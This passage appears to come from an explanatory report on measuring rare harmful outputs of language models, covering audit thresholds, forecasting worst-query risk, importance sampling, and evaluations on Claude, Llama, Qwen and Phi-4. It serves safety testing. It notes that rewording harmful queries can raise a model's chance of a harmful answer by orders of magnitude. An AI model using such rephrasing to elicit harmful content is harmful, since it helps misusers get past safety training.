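Williams and colleagues worked out a similar limit for their search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. They assumed that their audit would find every new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any sufficiently common type, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is the lowest rate $\theta$ that satisfies

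$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10] \le 0.005$$

With $N$ at about 700,000, $\theta$ is about 2.86 per 100,000 responses. A type at that rate would appear in the sample 20 times on average. An average of ten would not be enough, because the count would fall below ten by chance in almost half of all samples.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour, but a type just below the threshold could still occur about 2,800 times in 100 million responses. GPT-5.2's rate of extremist content was less than a third of the threshold, so the audit could easily have missed extremism if it had been a new type.

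The threshold also depends heavily on the audit being able to recognise a new type of misuse from ten examples. If it needed 20, the threshold would rise to about 4.8 per 100,000. The 700,000 conversations also date from after the release. By the same rule, an audit of 200,000 simulated conversations before release would cover only rates above 10 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues accept that deployment simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. In their example, a simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest future versions could deliberately include more conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for this.

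Testing only on harmful requests could give a much tighter bound on the misuse rate. Suppose a developer with the attempt rate in the invented example could reliably pick out harmful requests. It could collect 100,000 of them from about 32 million past requests and run the new model on those alone. A clean result would put the misuse rate below about 0.01 per 100,000 requests, compared with 3 for a clean result on 100,000 random requests. However, the bound would not cover harmful requests that the developer's filter missed.

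### Measuring how close a query came

A developer might need an impractical number of trials to see a rare harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and calls ordinary sampling infeasible in that range. At 1 in a billion, an evaluator would need 3 billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such output.

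Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare failures from a small test in which none occur. Language models generate text partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer tomorrow. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Two queries may both have produced refusals, but one with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 is a much more serious warning than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

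If $n$ people each send one query, and query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The queries most likely to produce a harmful answer often account for most of the overall risk. Suppose that 99 queries each have a 1 in a million chance of producing one, and another query has a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from that last query. Small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found cases where the overall risk was high although no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

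The compliance rate for a set of queries is their average elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues call the largest elicitation probability in the set the worst-query risk, and it indicates how well the best attack is likely to work. Forecasting this risk is useful for severe harms where a single success matters, but it doesn't estimate the number of misuses.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

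Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Higher probabilities get higher scores, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For high scores, the method assumes that

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

so a plot of $\ln S$ against the score is a straight line that slopes downwards. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line. Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel pattern is plausible here, but they do not prove it.

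They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the best of $n$ later queries, they look for the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from its previous step.)

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives the one-in-100 query a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 1 in 100,000. Then $a$ is about −12.63 and $b$ is about −37.77. For 100,000 queries, $\psi_n$ is about −2.08, and the forecast $p_n$ rises to about 0.00034.

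| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the best query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,700 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |

A quicker way to get the same numbers is to multiply the power of ten in the second column, which goes from 6 to 5, by 5/6 for each further tenfold increase in queries.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test. Doubling the probability for the one-in-1,000 query from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 would nearly quadruple the forecast for 100,000 queries, from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 760. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten scores makes the forecasts depend on which queries happened to be in the test.

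### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues simulated misusers. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment, then used the small sets to forecast results on the larger ones. The main experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training, all from 2024.

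They compared their method with a simpler one that assumes a log-normal distribution. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to predict the highest ones, so it extrapolates from typical queries rather than the most dangerous ones. The errors below are typical multiplicative errors, converted from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
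|---|---|---|
| Probability for the best query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries that usually work | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one success | 19 | 330 |

In the paper's headline result, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% did. If the 72% and the typical error of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The typical error fell from about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000.

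The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous mistake because they give developers a false sense of security. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk. That is probably the better error for a safety test to make, although a developer who keeps seeing false alarms may start to ignore them.

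These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. A computer can calculate this quickly without generating any answers, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the key word anywhere in them. The line's typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the later maximum would equal the highest probability already seen.

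The smaller experiment also included cases where no test query worked more than half the time but at least one later query did. The method predicted this 75% of the time. That figure counts only correct warnings, and a developer would also want to know how often the method gives false ones.

Jones and colleagues created their largest simulated deployment, of 500,000 queries, by reusing queries from the original 100,000. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation. That is possible, but if the trend departs even slightly from a straight line, the error would grow the further a forecaster extrapolated. They report that in one application, where the method slightly overestimated the true probabilities, errors tended to grow with the distance of the extrapolation. The simulation also left out the ability of real misusers to learn from a refusal.

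### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured harmful answers directly instead of relying on a fixed sentence. They took 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark, without any special wording to get past refusals. For each query, they recorded each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

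| Model | Queries with a harmful first answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling each query repeatedly changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with about 1,000 samples per query it gave harmful answers to more. A buyer who compared the two models on one answer per query could therefore pick the one that is more likely to give harmful answers to people who keep trying.

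The 74% is the share of queries that worked at least once in 10,000 tries, not a compliance rate, so a query that worked once counts the same as one that worked half the time. Errors by the judge could also inflate it. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than this, because false alarms can explain at most 17.9% of queries there. If the judge's false alarm rate is the same for all five models, most of the queries in Llama's 74% must have drawn a harmful answer.

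### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model, sampled answers from it, and corrected for its higher rate of harmful answers. The correction resembles reweighting early users, except that it applies to answers instead of requests.

For a query, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the unsafe version does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. From $k$ answers by the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is

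$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely to give any particular harmful answer. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. The evaluator would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers if they had sampled 500 from the original model instead.

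In practice, the weights differ from answer to answer, and a few large ones can make the estimate unreliable, as with reweighted users. The unsafe version must also be able to give every harmful answer the original might give. Angell and colleagues searched for an unsafe version that stayed close to the original, and generally matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

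Ordinary sampling could not confirm the smallest estimates. For one query, the method estimated that Phi-4 had about a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out queries for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful.

This version of importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The experiments covered small open models answering single questions, without the long written reasoning of recent systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling deliberately produces many failures during the test, which could be dangerous with agents if the failures are severe. It instead proposes training agents so that evaluators can forecast their worst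 failures from a small set of new tasks.

### New wordings and new questions

Angell and colleagues then asked another model to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed to trick the model, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording that raised it most.

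Choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some estimates will be too high by chance. But the researchers also checked with ordinary sampling, using 100 answers to each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings. Testing only one wording of each question can therefore greatly underestimate what a misuser will achieve by rephrasing.

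The 7,725 rewordings also provided a test of forecasting. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of them to an evaluation set and tried to predict the worst query among the rest. If a share $F(\tau)$ of the evaluation queries has a probability of at most $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 2% of the evaluation queries exceed $\tau$, for example, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The forecasts agreed well with the results for the unseen queries.

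This was an easy test, however. With 25 versions of each question and a random split, almost every question would have had versions in both sets, so the forecasts worked for new wordings of familiar questions. A harder test would have kept all versions of some questions out of the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast a probability higher than any in the evaluation set, because it gives a query with a higher probability no chance of appearing. Jones and colleagues' line can, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their own more direct measurements could improve that method.

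### When later queries are different

Both papers assume that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution. This isolates the effect of scale but leaves out much of what changes after a release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* warns that a deliberate or accidental shift in the inputs can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

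In the invented example, the line from 1,000 test queries predicted that the best of 100,000 later queries would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of working. Suppose 1 in 1,000 later queries comes from a skilled misuser and works 10% of the time. Then about 100 of the later queries would come from skilled misusers, and about ten of those would work. If skilled misusers appeared only after the release, the ten highest scores in the test could not have revealed them. Even if they had been there from the start, a random test of 1,000 queries would have had a 37% chance of including none of their queries.

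Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build tests from earlier use or small beta tests. Past use is the better source for ordinary failures, and changes in composition caused fairly modest errors in OpenAI's forecasts. But those forecasts were of average rates, and a few people with a new technique can completely change the worst-query risk while hardly affecting the average. Beta tests have the selection problems of any limited release, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that beta data don't capture later changes and that misusers may adapt to the model.

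Testers can also look for rare failures by searching for queries that cause them, as attackers do. This doesn't require the test queries to resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues object that a search may find failures too unusual to occur in real use, or may miss likely ones by searching among the wrong queries. They suggest combining search with forecasting, since the two methods rely on different assumptions. A forecast can indicate how soon someone might send a dangerous query.

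Their best answer to changing queries is to keep updating the forecast after release. A developer could estimate the elicitation probabilities of new queries as they arrive and refit the line. If the highest probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the developer would be warned before anyone was likely to get a harmful answer. This would work best when misusers improve gradually. If someone shares a query that works half the time, misuse could succeed on the same day the developer gets the first warning.
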